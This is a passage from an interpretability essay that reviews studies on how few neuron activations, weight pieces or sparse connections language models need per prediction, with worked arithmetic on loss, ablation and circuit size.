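Weak neuron activations are easier to test than reconstruction error. The neurons in an MLP layer together reproduce its output exactly, so a flawed dictionary can't be the cause of any damage from removing some of them. Weak activations are also the hardest part of a neuron's behaviour to describe. If a model barely uses them, an account of the model could leave them out.

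### Dropping the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in the companion paper to Cammarata's audit of neuron meanings. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of the one large MLP in an ordinary ("dense") model. A router picks a few experts for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

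The experts that the router picks for a token contain 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations, set the rest to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. This removed 92.2% of the selected experts' activations and raised the loss by 2.9%.

The damage could have been much greater, because many small contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose every neuron's output vector has length 1, the 320 strong activations are all 1 and the other 3,776 are all 0.1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong neurons' contributions sum to a length of about $\sqrt{320} \approx 18$, and the weak ones' to only about $0.1\sqrt{3776} \approx 6$. But if the weak neurons' vectors all pointed the same way, their contributions would sum to a length of about 378. Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations together, so their test would have revealed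 a large combined effect even if the weak activations were redundant with one another.

This method makes a new selection of neurons for every token, whereas deleting small singular values removes the same components for every input. A neuron left out for one token may be essential for the next, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. If each neuron in a dense model had an independent 7.8% chance of being selected, about 98% of them would be selected at least once within 50 tokens.

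### Why strong activations are easier to describe

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. Descriptions of the neurons were most precise for the strongest activations. So the activations the model depends on most tend to be the ones researchers can describe best.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Setting an activation of 10 to zero changes the residual stream ten times as much as setting an activation of 1 to zero, so strong activations usually seem more important in an ablation.

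The link with descriptions probably comes from how a neuron computes its activation. In this model, as in Qwen3-32B, the activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. If a token that fully matches what a neuron detects gives readings of 6 and 6, the product is 36, while a half match gives 3 and 3, for a product of 9. (This ignores the gate's nonlinear function, which mainly affects small and negative readings.) A token has to match both readings closely to produce a very strong activation, so the texts that produce one tend to have something in common. A weak activation can come from a partial match, a mixture of unrelated features or interference, and a short description is unlikely to cover all of these.

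This explains why weak activations look messy, but it doesn't show that they are noise. A weak response from the *Titanic* neuron could still help the model recognise that a text is about another ship.

An AI agent wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in several ways. In one test, a judge model used a description to distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles what the neuron detects. The same accuracy would also be less impressive in ordinary use for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fired on one passage in 1,000 and the judge misclassified 5% of passages of each kind, it would wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it correctly identified.

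In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 nats and at most 0.008 of that was restorable, the simulation would recover about 0.006. That is a good result for a short description, but it applies to one neuron at a time. Simulating thousands of neurons at once could let errors build up from layer to layer.

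The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is reassuring because a description that fitted only one dataset's quirks would probably fail this test.

A mode is a group of situations in which a neuron does the same job. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. A description of that neuron that mentioned only Colorado could score well overall and still be wrong whenever the neuron was responding to tornadoes.

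### The share falls but the number rises

The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept does not include the shared expert. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. The two percentages fit together if the shared expert has about 512 neurons in each layer:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Some of the shared expert's activations can therefore be dropped too, but the model needs a larger share of its active neurons than the original figure suggests.

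inneratom-ai then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
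| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold ($36 \times 21.5/37.9 \approx 20$).

These counts are upper limits, because the strongest activations aren't necessarily the smallest sufficient set. The 2.9% loss limit is also stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is fewer nats. This could account for some of the increase in the counts.

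Even so, if every neuron had a good description, an account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover about 286,000 activations. At ten words each, the descriptions would total nearly three million words, and they still wouldn't explain how the neurons affect one another.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond only to code. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with k-means, a standard method that groups similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which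 token it receives.

### Averages, rare tokens and long reasoning

As with reconstruction error, a small rise in the average loss can hide much worse predictions on a few tokens. If the loss started at 2.0 nats, a 2.9% rise would add 0.058 nats. If that rise were spread evenly, each correct token would become about 6% less likely, but if it all came from 1% of tokens, the correct token would become about 330 times less likely on those.

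Removing whole experts can do much more damage in one layer than in another. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied OLMoE, a model whose router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token in each of its 16 layers. They removed seven of the eight chosen experts from one layer at a time. The average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers they tested, and by 0.431 nats in the last layer.

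Engmann and colleagues also tested whether an expert's average activation strength predicts its importance. At 200 positions in each layer they tested, they compared the damage from removing the strongest active expert with the damage from removing the weakest. Strength did not reliably predict the damage in any of three models. The weight the router gave each expert for the particular token did predict the damage in OLMoE's last layer, but only weakly. These results suggest that strength can be a poor indicator of importance, but they don't contradict Tigges and colleagues, because experts are much larger than neurons and the strength here was an average over many texts.

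Long reasoning is especially vulnerable to rare errors, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that dropping weak activations caused a serious mistake on one token in 1,000. A solution of 3,000 tokens would have only a 5% chance of containing no such mistake ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). The model might notice and correct some of its mistakes, but others would lead to errors in the rest of the solution. The usual loss measurement doesn't capture this effect, because it scores each token as a continuation of the original text, not of the model's own output.

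Reasoning did need a repair in the experiment with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues restored it with what they call "double-negative activations", presumably those for which both of the neuron's readings are negative. A neuron's activation in this model is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

where $g$ is the gate's reading and $u$ is the other one. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but never goes below about −0.28. If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is 8.6. If both are −3, it is also positive, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, but it is only 0.43. A rule that keeps the strongest activations would therefore discard most double negatives. If the model needs them to reason, some weak activations are necessary for reasoning even though removing the weak ones hardly changes the average loss.

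The objection from testingthewaters about untested kinds of text also applies to the 2.9% figure, because the loss could rise much more on some of them.

### One behaviour needs far fewer neurons

Researchers find that much less of the network is needed when they study one behaviour instead of the whole prediction. Arora and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B prefers the verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents". Nearly all of the preference remained when they kept about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons active and set the others to their averages. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it.

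The number is so small partly because the test measures the difference between two scores. Suppose the model gives "are" a score of 12 and "is" a score of 10. If an ablation removed the model's knowledge that a verb comes next, both scores might fall by 8. The model would be much worse at predicting the text, but the difference would still be 2. Mean ablation also preserves each neuron's average activation, so the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found would not count as part of such a circuit, even if the model couldn't work without them.

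Changing an answer can take even fewer neurons. In Yavuz's experiments on the *Lion King* question, switching the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba" took as few as four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

Arora and colleagues' result also explains why neurons performed so much worse than dictionaries in earlier circuit studies. Those studies treated each coordinate of the MLP's output as a neuron, but each output coordinate mixes contributions from many hidden units. Using the hidden units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with dictionaries. Neuron circuits also don't need the error nodes that dictionary circuits do.

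### Splitting the weights into pieces

Another approach is to ask which parts of a model's weights it needs for each input. The weights are the same for every input, but most of them may have little effect on any one prediction. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Singular value decomposition also produces pieces of this form. Here, though, there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and training looks for pieces of which each input needs only a few. The method works as follows:

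1. For each input, a second network gives every piece $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from fully off to fully on.
3. Training rewards pieces and importance values that leave the model's output unchanged, and penalises high importance.

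The random strengths make the test stricter than removing everything unimportant. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unnecessary under the simpler test. But if the first is at half strength and the second is fully on, the score falls by 1.5, so both have to count as important.

Requiring the pieces a prediction doesn't need to be harmless in any combination rules out explanations that score perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decomposition with a separate piece for every training text, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text. Each text would need just one piece, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table.

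#### Results on a small language model

The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. The 2026 paper applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version sets the supposedly unimportant pieces to random strengths, and also uses an adversary to search for the strengths that do the most damage.

The decomposition produced 9,972 pieces that were ever important, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2.1%. In the table below, "compute recovered" is the share of the original training at which the model had reached the same loss.

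| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unimportant pieces removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The pieces together reproduce the model well, but keeping only the 205 rated as necessary for a token raised the loss by 0.22 nats compared with leaving every piece on. The pieces rated unimportant therefore still contribute something as a group.

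The table also helps show how large the 2.9% rise in Qwen's loss is. In this small model, a 4.8% rise, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to undoing almost three-quarters of the training, though the relationship will be different in a larger model.

The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.83 between the original and altered predictions after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its attack, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore make the model much worse than guessing.

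Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to resist such attacks better, but they don't think it should resist every possible attack. An adversary with thousands of unimportant pieces to choose from can find rare combinations in which small amounts of interference add up. They describe the inactive parts of the model as somewhat involved in its output, but say this matters only in extremely rare cases. On this view, leaving them out makes an explanation slightly incomplete but much shorter.

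Linsefors, a co-author of the paper, also argues against superposition in MLP neurons based on the number of pieces. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and the decomposition found fewer important pieces than that, even counting those in the attention layers. If the MLPs were computing many more things than they have neurons, one might expect more pieces. The argument depends on whether the decomposition separated the model's mechanisms properly, but in some decompositions Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a single piece took part in two unrelated computations.

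The method also leaves some of the explanation to another transformer, the one that decides which pieces matter. Identifying the important pieces doesn't explain how they interact inside the model's nonlinear functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study those interactions.

### Training models with few connections

Researchers can train a model to have fewer connections from the start instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept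 over many coordinates.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 nats, or about 86% probability on the right answer, with everything outside the circuit set to its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged task performance.

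The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals, one that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. A model determined whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and long lists did make the model close too few brackets. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on ordinary text, because the explanation predicted behaviour in an unusual situation.

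The comparison with dense models also shows that a model can reach this level of performance without such tangled circuits. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

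Some parts of these circuits are still hard to interpret. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may help a model, or that wider models might eliminate it. Even the parts in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Gao and colleagues' simplified account of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels, with 1,217 connections between them.

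A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Gao and colleagues also tried to explain dense models by training sparse ones alongside them, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.
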